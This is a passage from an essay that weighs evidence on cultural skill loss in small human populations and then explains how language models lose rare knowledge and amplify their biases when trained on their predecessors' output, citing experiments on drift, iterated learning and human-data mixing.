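| Stone point types in Texas, 13,000 to 400 years ago | Foraging | No | Global temperature |
| A change from nets to hooks in California, 950 to 700 years ago | Foraging | Apparently not | Probably the costs and benefits of fishing |

Kline and Boyd's Oceanian study looked only at tools for marine foraging. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) covered all kinds of food-getting tools in the 40-group sample. Differences in population size, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in the number of parts.

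In the Californian study, Codding and Jones tried to distinguish lost skill from a change in which methods were worth using. They reasoned that if a shrinking population had lost the skill of net fishing, people should have changed slowly to a simpler method they already had. Instead, the people there switched quickly to a new kind of hook. Population density did fall, but both explanations fit that, since net fishing needs several people and a hook needs one. By the same reasoning, the gradual decline of bone tools at Rocky Cape looks more like lost skill than a sudden change in which tools were worth making, though it could also reflect slowly falling demand.

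Two supportive studies out of eight sounds bad for Henrich's model, but I would not put much weight on the count.

The 20-group sample appears twice, and the 49-group sample is an enlarged version of it. Henrich and colleagues argue that the Californian study didn't really test either explanation. Excluding the duplicates and that study leaves two studies in favour and three against. Henrich and colleagues would add eight more that their critics left out, on languages, cities, archaeological sites and apes. For example, Bromham and colleagues found that larger Polynesian populations gain words faster and smaller ones lose them faster.

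The split between farmers and foragers matters more, since the Tasmanians were foragers and no forager study in the table supports the model. Henrich and colleagues blame the population figures, because most of the forager studies used head counts of local groups instead of counting everyone who shares skills. The North American sample treats nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although they intermarried, formed raiding alliances and held annual communal rituals. The head counts also look unreliable. Henrich and colleagues compared the main source for these studies with better census figures for 15 groups in and around California, and the two agreed for only one group. For the North Foothills Yokuts, the main source gives 360 people and the census gives 3,900. Errors this large could easily hide a real relationship.

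Collard and colleagues reply that the studies of food producers mostly obtained their population figures in the same way and still found an effect. This isn't a strong defence, because the 40-group study took most of its figures from a different archive, and its populations include Korea, Rwanda and Vietnam, which have much clearer boundaries than neighbouring Shoshone groups. Their better reply is that foragers tend to have more complex tools in less productive environments, where we would expect fewer people. More accurate head counts would therefore support the model only if they showed that forager populations are largest where food is scarcest. Henrich and colleagues think that environment and population can both matter, and that trade and mobility affect how many people share skills. People in a thinly spread population might therefore learn from many others, but testing this would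 require measurements of contact that the forager studies lack.

The positive results for food producers are also open to doubt. Larger societies often have specialists such as blacksmiths and carpenters, who can master harder skills because they practise more. Vaesen and colleagues point out that this would make tools more complex even though fewer people learn each craft, and that neither supportive study controlled for it. Henrich and colleagues answer that specialisation is itself partly a result of accumulated knowledge. That may be true, but a correlation between population and toolkits can't separate the two processes.

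Many of the farming groups were larger than the largest forager group, which had about 12,000 people, so Collard and colleagues suggested in 2013 that population size might matter only above some threshold. If that is right, differences in population size would have had little effect in populations close to Tasmania's size.

Evidence from earlier prehistory doesn't resolve the dispute. Powell, Shennan and Thomas took Europe's population density at the time when art, new kinds of weapons and other signs of modern behaviour became established there, and used genetic data to estimate when other regions reached the same density. The dates matched the archaeology in Africa and the Levant, but not in much of Asia. Later genetic estimates suggest that Europe's population was unusually low at that time, and that Africa's was shrinking when the same behaviours first appeared there. Estimates that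 can change this much are a poor test of the model.

### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can control how many teachers each person has. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video about making an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried to draw one in a computer game over 15 rounds. Larger groups developed more effective designs, Science News reported in *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*. The experiment also produced something like the supposed Tasmanian effect. According to Henrich and colleagues, small groups were much more likely to switch to a simple, low-reward tool and permanently lose the ability to make a complex, high-reward one.

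In experiments on image editing and knot tying, Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) found that access to more demonstrators helped learners maintain these skills. Learners had up to five demonstrators and knew how well each had done. In the knot-tying experiment, they overwhelmingly chose to watch only one.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite with paper planes. Some of their 543 participants, all university students, worked in chains of eight generations and built planes after seeing one, two or four from the previous generation. Others worked alone and built eight planes each. Everyone in the chains had to look at all the planes available to them, for the same average time per plane.

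Larger groups began with an advantage, since the best of their first planes flew further and their planes varied more. Yet only the smallest groups improved. Between the first generation and the eighth, average flight distance rose by 1.21 metres among people who saw one plane. It rose by 0.22 metres among those who saw two and fell by 0.23 metres among those who saw four, but neither of these changes was statistically significant. People working alone improved by 1.38 metres.

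To find out why, Fay and colleagues had raters compare photographs of 1,449 pairs of planes from successive generations. Participants in every condition copied better planes more closely, but the more planes they saw, the less their own resembled any of them. Fay and colleagues suspect that the extra planes overloaded people's memory, though participants may also have combined features from several designs. Henrich's model assumes that the copying loss α stays constant as the population grows, but in this experiment it may have grown with the number of planes participants saw.

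The results of these experiments probably differ because bad examples were easier to ignore in some than in others. Derex's and Muthukrishna's participants could find the best performer and disregard the rest, as learners do in Henrich's model. Fay's participants could not, so additional examples gave them more to remember as well as more to choose from.

The plane task is also weak evidence about the loss of hard skills. A person who sees only one plane has no choice of teacher, so in Henrich's equation the average can rise only if learners usually improve on what they copy. The average did rise, but people working alone improved about as much, which suggests that ordinary trial and error was enough to produce the gain. Fay's results therefore count against the claim that having more people to copy always helps, but not against the claim that small groups struggle to maintain skills that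 are difficult to copy.

Bell studied a harder skill outside the laboratory, among women in Tonga learning a traditional weaving technique. He estimated α and β from their work and found that the skill could plausibly decline if instructors weren't good enough. Tongans had lost the technique after European contact, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum. This supports the idea that difficult skills depend on good teachers, but the loss followed contact with outsiders, not isolation.

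### What the model can claim without Tasmania

Even if the Tasmanian case fails, Henrich's model still implies that a larger pool of teachers helps a population keep a hard skill, provided that learners can recognise a good teacher and learn from that person without being distracted by everyone else. Experiments with students support this, but they do not show how long a population of thousands would take to lose a skill, or that any isolated population has lost one because it had too few teachers.

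The model also doesn't support the claim that isolation alone makes people less skilled. If the critics are right, the Tasmanians are a counterexample, since a few thousand people kept canoe-building, basketry and a large body of songs and stories through some 10,000 years without outside contact. Whichever side is right about the bone points, Tasmania is poor evidence about what will happen to a lineage of models that trains on its own unfiltered text, because the Tasmanians still had feedback from the world.

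## How rare knowledge is lost when a model trains on its predecessor's output

A lineage of models that trains on its own unfiltered text gets no such feedback. If one model's text leaves out a word or a fact, the next model has no other source for it.

In the simplest case, a model trains on a corpus and writes a new corpus of the same size, and a new model trains only on that. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, identified three kinds of error that can build up as this cycle repeats.

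The main error, *statistical approximation error*, comes from finite samples. A corpus contains only some of what its author could have written, and rare things are the most likely to be missing. *Functional expressivity error* arises when a model is too simple for its data. A model that can only fit a single bell curve to data with two separate humps will put a lot of probability in the gap between them, however much data it has. Without the other errors, this would do damage only once, because the next model could reproduce the single hump perfectly. *Functional approximation error* comes from the training procedure, which may miss the best fit even when the model is flexible enough and the data are unlimited.

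Shumailov and colleagues also distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases at the edges of the original distribution, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original distribution and is often much less varied. Training on finite samples is enough to cause both.

### A word that occurs three times

Suppose a word makes up 1 in 10,000 of the words a model writes, and the model writes a corpus of 30,000 words. On average the word will appear three times, but the probability that it won't appear at all is

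$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{30{,}000} \approx e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

A new model that learns by counting words then gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can get it back.

The 5 per cent risk applies to a single generation, but the word has to survive every generation, and its frequency changes along the way. If it appears once instead of three times, the next model gives it a probability of 1 in 30,000, and the risk of losing it at the next step rises to 37 per cent. If it appears six times, the risk falls for a while.

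Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how these risks add up. If a word occurs λ times in the original corpus, the probability that it has disappeared after *k* generations is approximately

$$e^{-\lambda g_k}, \quad \text{where } g_1 = 1 \text{ and } g_{k+1} = 1-e^{-g_k}$$

They proved that $g_k$ always lies between 1/*k* and 3/*k*, so the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus. The formula gives these probabilities of loss:

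| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 1 generation | After 12 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 86% | 98% |
| 3 | 5% | 64% | 94% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 23% | 82% |
| 30 | practically 0 | 1% | 56% |
| 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

The words that survive become more common. Sampling is unbiased, so words that started with three occurrences still average three, counting the lost ones as zero. Only about 36 per cent of them last twelve generations, so the survivors occur more than eight times on average. Words that were equally rare in the human text end up either missing or overused. The same arithmetic applies to a fact that a model can learn only from explicit mentions, such as where an obscure person lived.

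If the process continues for long enough, a single word will fill the entire corpus. Shumailov and colleagues show that each word's chance of being the last one equals its original frequency. But complete collapse takes roughly as many generations as the corpus has words. Suresh and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a million words per generation, where it would take on the order of a million generations, so the early losses matter much more for a real lineage of models.

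### A bell curve that narrows

Now suppose the data are measurements, such as people's heights, and the model is a bell curve with a mean and a variance. Each generation draws *n* values from the curve and fits a new curve to them by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. The new variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. This tends to be too small, because the mean of a sample is closer to the sampled values than the true mean is. On average,

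$$E[\sigma^2_{k+1}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_k$$

With 100 values, each generation keeps on average 0.99 of the previous variance. After 100 generations that leaves $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent.

Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the average variance the same forever. Yet Shumailov and colleagues proved that every lineage's variance eventually shrinks to zero. This is possible because chance multiplies the variance by a slightly different factor each generation. Factors of 0.8 and 1.2 average 1, but applying one after the other leaves 0.96 of the original variance. Most lineages therefore narrow, while a few very wide ones keep the average up. In the uncorrected example, the same effect leaves the typical lineage with only about 13 per cent of its variance after 100 generations, compared with an average of 37 per cent.

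All of this assumes that the sample never grows. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also describes error that grows without limit when every generation has the same sample size. If the sample started at 100 and doubled every generation, the average losses would be 1 per cent, then half a per cent, then a quarter, and so on, and the curve would keep about 98 per cent of its variance no matter how many generations followed. A model can write as much text as its developer pays for, so sampling loss depends partly on how much the developer spends.

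### The same factor in population genetics

Geneticists had the factor 1 − 1/*n* long before anyone trained a language model. To see where it comes from, pick two words at random from a corpus of *n* words, putting the first back before picking the second, and let *H* be the probability that they differ. In the next corpus, there is a 1/*n* chance of picking the same position twice, in which case the words must be identical. Otherwise they are two separate draws from the previous corpus's frequencies, and they differ with probability *H*. On average, then,

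$$H_{k+1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)H_k$$

This is the *Wright–Fisher model*, the standard description of genetic drift in a population of fixed size, with words in place of copies of a gene. Suresh and colleagues quote a result by Seddik and colleagues in which the same factor determines how long a lineage of models with two possible words keeps both.

However, *H* is a poor measure of rare knowledge. In a corpus of 30,000 words, it falls by only 0.04 per cent in twelve generations, because common words account for almost all of it. Over the same period, nearly two-thirds of the words that started with three occurrences disappear.

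### The jackrabbit experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested their argument on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue passages from those articles, and used the continuations to train the next generation. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 115 to 34. Training on generated text raised the perplexity of later models by 20 to 28 points, so they predicted human text less well than the first model but still much better than a model with no fine-tuning.

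One prompt concerned the masons who built medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled but relevant passage about architecture. By generation 5 the continuation was a long list of languages, and by generation 9 it was about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits. Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases to test whether repetition like this was causing the collapse, but perplexity doubled.

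Later models produced more text that the first model gave a high probability, but also more that the first model would almost never have written. They were losing genuine rare sentences and making more mistakes.

This experiment is weaker evidence for the sampling argument than it first appears, because the models generated text by *beam search* rather than random sampling. Beam search keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and outputs the most probable one at the end. It systematically avoids improbable words, so some rare words would disappear even from an infinitely long corpus. Human text also kept entering the lineage through the prompts, which would have slowed the decline. The experiment shows that a lineage can degrade under these conditions, but not how much of the damage came from finite samples.

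### Where drift predicts the loss and where it fails

Le separated the two by predicting what sampling alone would do. The model in the Darwin lineage was a *trigram model*, which chooses each word mostly based on the two words before it. For the prediction, Le ignored word order and drew the words of each new corpus at random, in proportion to their counts in the previous one.

The simulation correctly predicted that the Darwin lineage would keep only 0.20 of its rare words, those outside the 1,000 most frequent. For a lineage that began with *Moby-Dick*, the predicted and actual figures were both 0.18. Le fitted no parameters to the results, yet the simulation's largest error was 0.028 across all the generations and mixtures of human and synthetic text that Le compared with it.

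The match is impressive, but we should expect some of it. A trigram model produces each word about as often as the word appears in its training corpus, so its vocabulary should drift much as it would if words were drawn at random from that corpus. The simulation also accounts only for the missing words. It doesn't include word order, so it can't explain the rise in perplexity in the Darwin lineage or the smaller rise, by a factor of 4.1, in the Melville lineage.

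Drift is more useful as a baseline. If a lineage loses words faster than drift predicts, its models must be causing additional losses. If it loses them more slowly, something must be restoring them. Le found a likely case of faster loss in a tiny neural network that wrote one character at a time. After six generations of training from scratch, it had only 4 per cent of its original rare-word coverage. It had misspelled most of the rare words in the first generation, so most of this loss came from imperfect learning.

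OPT-125m departed from the baseline in the other direction, eventually keeping more of its rare words than expected from drift. Le fine-tuned the original pretrained model afresh for each of ten generations, using plain random sampling and no human prompts. The first copy kept 0.75 of the rare words, slightly less than the 0.78 expected from drift, but the tenth generation still had 0.59, compared with an expected 0.33. Although it kept these words, the model became worse at predicting human text, and its perplexity rose from 47 to 102.

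### Pretrained weights as a reserve

The extra words most likely came from OPT-125m's original training, since every generation restarted from those weights. A word missing from the latest corpus could therefore still come back, unlike in the counting example, where a count of zero is permanent.

Le tested this with abstracts of computational linguistics papers from 2023 to 2026, all written after OPT-125m's pretraining. In some lineages each generation restarted from the original weights, and in others it started from its predecessor's. Both kinds trained on 30 per cent human text in every generation. Le compared them with lineages that trained on human text alone and measured the extra penalty for each rare word in *nats* (natural-log units).

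The lineages that restarted had an excess penalty of 0.48 nats per rare word, compared with 0.21 per frequent word. Those that inherited their weights had an excess penalty of 0.83 nats per rare word. Restarting models therefore typically gave the right rare word about 62 per cent of the probability that the comparison models gave it, and inheriting models about 44 per cent. The inheriting lineages were still getting worse by 0.07 nats per generation, while the restarting ones had nearly levelled off. Each round of fine-tuning seems to have overwritten some of the knowledge in the original weights.

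Another of Le's tests shows that restarting from old weights protects only the knowledge those weights contain. Le invented 2,000 people and trained models on sentences about which city each one lived in. When nobody moved and 30 per cent of the text was fresh, lineages that restarted gave the right city for 19 per cent of people, compared with 65 per cent for lineages that inherited the previous model's weights. OPT-125m's pretraining included nothing about these people, so restarting brought back no useful knowledge and discarded what the previous model had learned.

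Experiments that restart from a pretrained model may therefore understate how much rare knowledge would be lost if developers trained a new model from scratch on text written mostly by its predecessors. The new model would have no earlier training on human text to draw on, only whatever human text remained in its training data.

### Tests on larger models

Guo and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models for ten generations, the largest models for which there is a detailed record of what disappears first. They tracked 50 grammatical constructions, ranked by frequency, and measured variety by *entropy*, which is high when a text uses many constructions often. In one of the models, the rarest quarter of constructions kept only 32 per cent of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88 per cent.

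This confirms that rare forms disappear first in much larger models, but drift is unlikely to be the main reason. Each generation produced 50,000 passages, so even a fairly rare construction should occur hundreds of times. According to the formula for rare words, something that occurs a hundred times has almost no chance of vanishing in ten generations. The sampling settings are a likelier cause. The models used a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least probable words at each step, both of which suppress rare choices in every generation, however large the corpus. The models' own learning biases may also have contributed.

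The way a developer sets random seeds can make the loss of rare knowledge far worse. Computers produce random numbers from a starting value called a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) noticed that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, gives every text in a batch the same random draws if the user sets one seed for the whole batch. A word favoured by the draw at the fifth position, for example, then appears there in many unrelated texts. The next model learns to favour that word, and if the developer uses the same seed again, the same draw favours it even more.

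Liu and Han trained eight models of one to four billion weights on their own text for three generations. In one model, using the same random seed for every text in every generation reduced the proportion of four-word sequences that were unique from 0.98 to 0.15. The proportion fell only to 0.95 when they changed the shared seed each generation, and barely changed when every text had its own seed. Sharing a seed matters because the texts are no longer independent samples. In Liu and Han's simplified model, 2,100 texts with shared random draws have about as much sampling error for a rare word as two independent texts. A corpus's nominal size can therefore be a very poor guide to how much drift to expect.

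They looked for this fault in one published experiment, on a model with 27 billion weights, and found signs of it. In one generation's training data, three-quarters of the texts each appeared between 54 and 60 times. We don't know how many other reports of rapid collapse have the same cause. The fault can't explain Shumailov and colleagues' results, because they generated text with beam search, which doesn't use random draws.

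Proper seeds did not prevent all degradation either. With independent draws, five of Liu and Han's eight models slowly got worse, and their perplexity rose to between about 1.3 and 2 times its starting value. The other three became incoherent. By the third generation, one was writing long runs of brackets and punctuation, yet its score for unique sequences stayed close to perfect because each run was different. The gradual loss of rare words can't explain this incoherence, and Liu and Han did not establish whether their training method or their prompts caused it.

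A single generation of copying can be harmless or even useful. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that models learned faster from a mixture of natural text and synthetic rephrasings of it. But models trained on mixtures that included textbook-style passages written entirely by a model did notably worse on other kinds of text, especially with little training data. All these models had human text in the mixture and trained for only one round, so the good results are consistent with rare knowledge being lost when each model trains only on its predecessor's output. But they make it hard to infer from small closed experiments that any synthetic data will damage a large model.

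### Is this Henrich's mechanism?

Le calls the trigram result "Henrich's lossy transmission", as opposed to knowledge going out of date. The distinction is fair, since Darwin's book did not change while the models were copying it. But the trigram lineages show only drift, which Henrich treated as a rival explanation.

In reply to a critic, Henrich wrote that his model applies wherever people favour successful or prestigious teachers and learn from them imperfectly. Each model in an unfiltered lineage also learns imperfectly, but it has only one teacher and copies that teacher's good and bad sentences alike.

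*Effective population size and cultural evolution* (Premo, 2016) compares Henrich's model with an earlier one by Shennan, in which large populations do better because drift is weaker. It finds that strengthening the preference for skilled teachers raises the effective population size under Shennan's assumptions but lowers it under Henrich's, so a single "effective size" can't represent both effects.

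Drift also has no critical size like Henrich's, because a larger sample only slows the loss. The larger models don't provide evidence for his mechanism either, because Guo and colleagues sorted constructions by frequency, not by how hard they are to learn.

An unfiltered lineage fits Henrich's equation better with *N* set to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, which leaves an average change of −α + 0.577β, the ordinary copying error with no gain from choosing a teacher. The number of words in the corpus affects the accuracy of each copy, so it belongs in α and β rather than *N*. Raising *N* would require training many different successors and reliably identifying the best one.

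## How repeated copying moves output towards the learner's own biases

Random changes have no consistent direction, but learners also make errors that lean one way. A child who has rarely heard "wrung" may say "wringed", while few children make regular verbs irregular. If every learner in a chain leans the same way, these errors add up instead of cancelling out.

Cognitive scientists call such a chain *iterated learning*. Each learner sees some examples, infers a rule that could have produced them, and uses it to produce examples for the next learner. The linguist Simon Kirby introduced the model in 2001 to study how languages acquire their structure. A lineage of language models fits this description, except that the inferred rule is spread across billions of weights.

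### Where a chain of Bayesian learners ends up

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens when each learner follows Bayes' rule. The learner begins with a *prior*, which gives every hypothesis *h* a probability before any examples arrive. After seeing examples *d*, the learner updates it:

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

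The prior covers everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including limited memory and earlier learning. It need not be a conscious or innate belief.

Suppose the learner then picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, far enough down the chain, the probability that a learner holds a hypothesis equals its prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

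Take two languages, A and B, with priors of 0.7 and 0.3. Each learner hears one sentence, which points to the speaker's real language nine times out of ten. A learner who hears a sentence pointing to B gives B a probability of

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.79$$

If the sentence points to A, the probability of B is only about 0.05. Overall, a learner taught by a B speaker ends up speaking A 28 per cent of the time, and a learner taught by an A speaker ends up speaking B 12 per cent of the time. These switches balance when the probability of A is 0.7, because 0.7 × 0.12 equals 0.3 × 0.28.

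The table shows the probability that a learner speaks A in a chain that started with a B speaker.

| Sentences each learner hears | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

A chain that starts with A falls to 0.70 instead. The starting data are a single piece of evidence, whereas the prior affects every learner's inference.

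Drift leaves a word's average frequency unchanged, and separate lineages lose different words. The learner's bias moves that average towards the same value in every lineage. Larger samples slow this movement but don't change where it ends, provided that sample size stays constant across generations and some chance of error remains. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that the learner's prior need not dominate if the samples grow slowly from one generation to the next.

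Learners in a Bayesian chain keep switching languages, and in the long run three in ten speak B. The chain therefore does not lose B permanently, whereas a word-counting model can lose a word for good.

### How a weak bias can have a strong effect

The result changes if learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking one at random. Suppose half the sentences are equally likely in both languages, and the rest are as informative as before. Learners who pick at random still end up speaking A 70 per cent of the time. Those who choose the most probable language speak A whenever the sentence they hear is uninformative. By Griffiths and Kalish's formula, they end up speaking it 92 per cent of the time. That figure would be the same if the prior for A were anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, so a slight bias would have as much effect as a fairly strong one.

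The amount of data each learner sees can affect the final output of repeated copying as well as how quickly the output changes. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes a simulation in which learners slightly favoured regular languages. The less data they saw, the more regular the languages became, while the strength of the bias made no difference.

It is unclear which kind of learner a neural network resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that we can interpret its usual training method as choosing the most probable hypothesis, but Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, warn that networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. But small networks do amplify their biases. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi and colleagues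 with 300 generations of ten networks each. The networks learned words like "most", which stay true as more things fit the description, more easily than words for an even number of things, for example. Their languages started out random and came to favour the easier kind.

### What a need to communicate adds

Repeated copying can favour output that is easy to learn but not very useful. In a 2008 experiment that Kirby describes, each person learned made-up words for about half of 27 scenes, each showing a coloured shape in motion, and then had to name all 27. Their answers were used to teach the next person. The words were random at first. After ten generations the languages were much easier to learn, but mainly because they had lost words, and one had only two left. The remaining words divided up the scenes systematically, for example by labelling the movement and ignoring the colour.

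The simplest possible language, which linguists call *degenerate*, has one word for everything. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*, Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) gave people a reason to keep different words for different things. Pairs of participants learned a language, then played a game in which one named a scene so that the other could pick it out. The experimenters passed one player's final words on to the next pair. The languages became compositional, with one part of each word for the shape and another for the texture.

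Structure appeared only when the language had to be both easy to learn and useful. When the same pair kept playing the game and no new learners arrived, the two players could tell the scenes apart but had a separate, unrelated word for each.

Participants might have borrowed this structure from the languages they already spoke. To check, Kirby and colleagues simulated learners whose only bias was towards languages with short descriptions. Learning alone produced degenerate languages, communication alone produced languages of unrelated words, and the two together produced compositional languages.

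### From Bayesian learners to language models

Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, applied this theory to language models that learn from one another's output. Each model learns from its predecessor's examples, applies what it learned to a task, and then writes examples for its successor. The task rules out hypotheses that don't work, much as Kirby's game ruled out a language with one word for everything. Ren and colleagues argue that the chain of models will settle on whichever remaining hypothesis has the highest prior, or at least a higher prior than similar ones.

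Repeated learning can help or harm because it strengthens a model's biases whether they favour truth or cliché. If a model slightly favours a good rule over a bad one, it can come to use the good rule consistently. But if it slightly favours one of two good rules, the other disappears.

Ren and colleagues present the amplification as guaranteed, which seems too strong. In the example with A and B, learners who choose the most probable language still switch to B occasionally. If every sentence were informative, they would speak each language half the time. The proof also assumes that every learner has the same prior, which is unrealistic for people but close to true for a lineage that restarts from the same weights each generation.

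The researchers tested the theory on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models. Each model had to work out which objects switched on a light, then write examples for the next model. The results supported the theory's predictions, but the models learned from examples in their prompts, and their weights did not change.

### The rise and fall of structure in self-trained models

Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, argue that what researchers usually call drift in self-trained models is output moving towards what suits the models. Guo and colleagues tested this idea in the most detail, using two 2023 models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each of the ten generations restarted from the original pretrained weights and trained on its predecessor's continuations of short prompts. They repeated each condition five times.

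Their main measure was a score for systematic structure, which is high when sentences with similar meanings have similar grammatical forms. For example, two sentences about one person giving something to another might both name the giver first, then the gift, then the recipient. Human writing scored 0.43 on average.

In some lineages, Guo and colleagues kept only 70 per cent of the text, chosen either at random or for usefulness. A larger model judged usefulness by scoring whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage's statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning. The table gives the scores for LLaMA-2.

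| Generation | All text kept | Random 70% | Most useful 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

Mistral's score followed the same pattern, rising to 0.48 and then falling to 0.34 without a filter. Scores also rose and then fell on a separate test, in which the models converted unfamiliar sentences into logical notation.

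Guo and colleagues attribute the early rise to simplification, which at first makes language more systematic but later removes useful distinctions. Similarly, according to *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, human languages that are losing words pass through increasingly stable stages. The rise could also have come from removing noise in the human text, so Guo and colleagues started other lineages from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. The score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

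The lineages became more alike, which is the better evidence for bias over drift. Drift alone should make separate lineages grow apart, but the word distributions of the five unfiltered LLaMA-2 runs moved closer together, and their final structure scores all lay between 0.29 and 0.33. The change also had a consistent direction, towards regular verb forms. In English, the proportion of regular forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87, and by the end the models were writing "swimmed" and "wringed". Verb forms also became more regular in German and Turkish.

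However, the lineages may not have been approaching the original model's prior. If they were, they should have ended up writing like that model before any fine-tuning. Since it learned to imitate human text, we would expect its text to score closer to 0.43 than 0.31. Some of the decline probably came from the sampling settings, which favoured common words in every generation. The final score was 0.24 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.37 at 1.0. Fine-tuning may also have added errors.

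The outside information that the judge brought from its training on human text is also a simpler explanation for the filter result than a need to communicate. Random selection removed just as much text and had almost no effect, so the benefit came from how the judge chose. A judge from a different model family worked almost as well (0.47), so it is less likely that the filter merely selected text resembling the judge's own writing. Unlike Kirby's players, neither judge took part in a conversation, so the experiment shows that an outside judge of usefulness can preserve structure, but not that models would preserve it by talking among themselves. Even with the filter, LLaMA-2's vocabulary fell from about 28,400 words to 22,800, compared with 14,200 without it.

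Guo and colleagues measured structure only in English. They also always restarted from the same pretrained weights, so they did not test what happens when each model inherits its predecessor's weights.

### Do biases always grow?

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, a mystical tone and contempt for people, then tracked those traits over repeated rounds of self-training. When each generation restarted from the original model and was trained to imitate its predecessor's text, the traits mostly faded or stayed the same. In one set of 270 trials, only 12 showed substantial growth. Growth was also sensitive to small changes, and in one case increasing the number of initial training examples from 24 to 26 turned it into decline. When traits did grow, the models usually became less coherent, and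 one ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

This fits Griffiths and Kalish's result quite well, and it contradicts the idea that any bias grows once it enters a loop. A planted trait is not part of the original model's prior, so we would expect it to fade as each generation restarts from that model, and to fade more slowly when each generation learns from more examples. With enough examples, the mystical tone lasted at least 20 rounds.

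Traits grew reliably when each model inherited its predecessor's weights and trained to prefer the predecessor's answers over the original model's. This differs from repeated copying because the training explicitly rewards moving away from the original model. The growth mostly disappeared when Roe and colleagues restarted from the original model each time.

A bias the model already has may behave differently from a planted one. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang (2025) trained the small model GPT-2 on its own continuations of political text and found that the continuations leaned further right each generation. This continued even when Wang used methods that reduced model collapse, so keeping a lineage's output varied and fluent doesn't necessarily keep it balanced.

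### Loops without any retraining

Output can move towards a model's biases even if its weights never change. Hintze and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture from a prompt. A second model, LLaVA, described the picture, and its description became the next prompt. They ran 700 of these loops for 100 rounds each, with varied prompts and seven temperature settings. Every loop ended on one of about 12 stock subjects, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes a loop that began with a prime minister studying strategy documents while trying to sell a fragile peace deal. It ended on a formal room with nobody in it.

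Other pairs of models also converged. Particle News' *AI image loops collapse into 12 generic motifs study finds* reports that loops running for 1,000 rounds sometimes jumped to a different stock subject after a long stable period. We would expect this if a few outcomes had high prior probability and the chain could still move between them. The subjects that loops settle on seem to depend on the models. *Patterns that Connect*, an artwork by Leon-Etienne Kühr, used a similar loop and frequently produced "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink".

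The output of these loops becomes less varied, but the image generator doesn't lose the ability to produce what disappears. It could still draw a prime minister if asked. The loops also resemble Kirby's chains without the communication game, because nothing rewards a description for helping someone identify the original picture.

Models' judgements of their own work can shift in the same way. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), models including GPT-4 and Gemini repeatedly criticised and revised their own answers. Over ten rounds, the scores they gave themselves rose much faster than the quality of their answers, so a loop that relies on these scores could appear to be improving after the answers have stopped getting better.

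## How much human data prevents collapse

A lineage of models degrades fastest when every model after the first trains only on its predecessor's text. Developers can also include human text, because old human text still exists and people keep writing more. The amount needed to prevent collapse depends partly on how much of the earlier data is kept when each generation adds its own.

Researchers have compared three ways of choosing the training data for successive models. Under *replacement*, each generation's output replaces all earlier data, so only the first model trains on human text. Under *accumulation*, every model trains on the original data plus everything its predecessors have produced. Under *subsampling*, the pool of data grows in the same way, but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size, as a developer might choose to do if training on everything were too expensive.

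### Why errors add up under replacement

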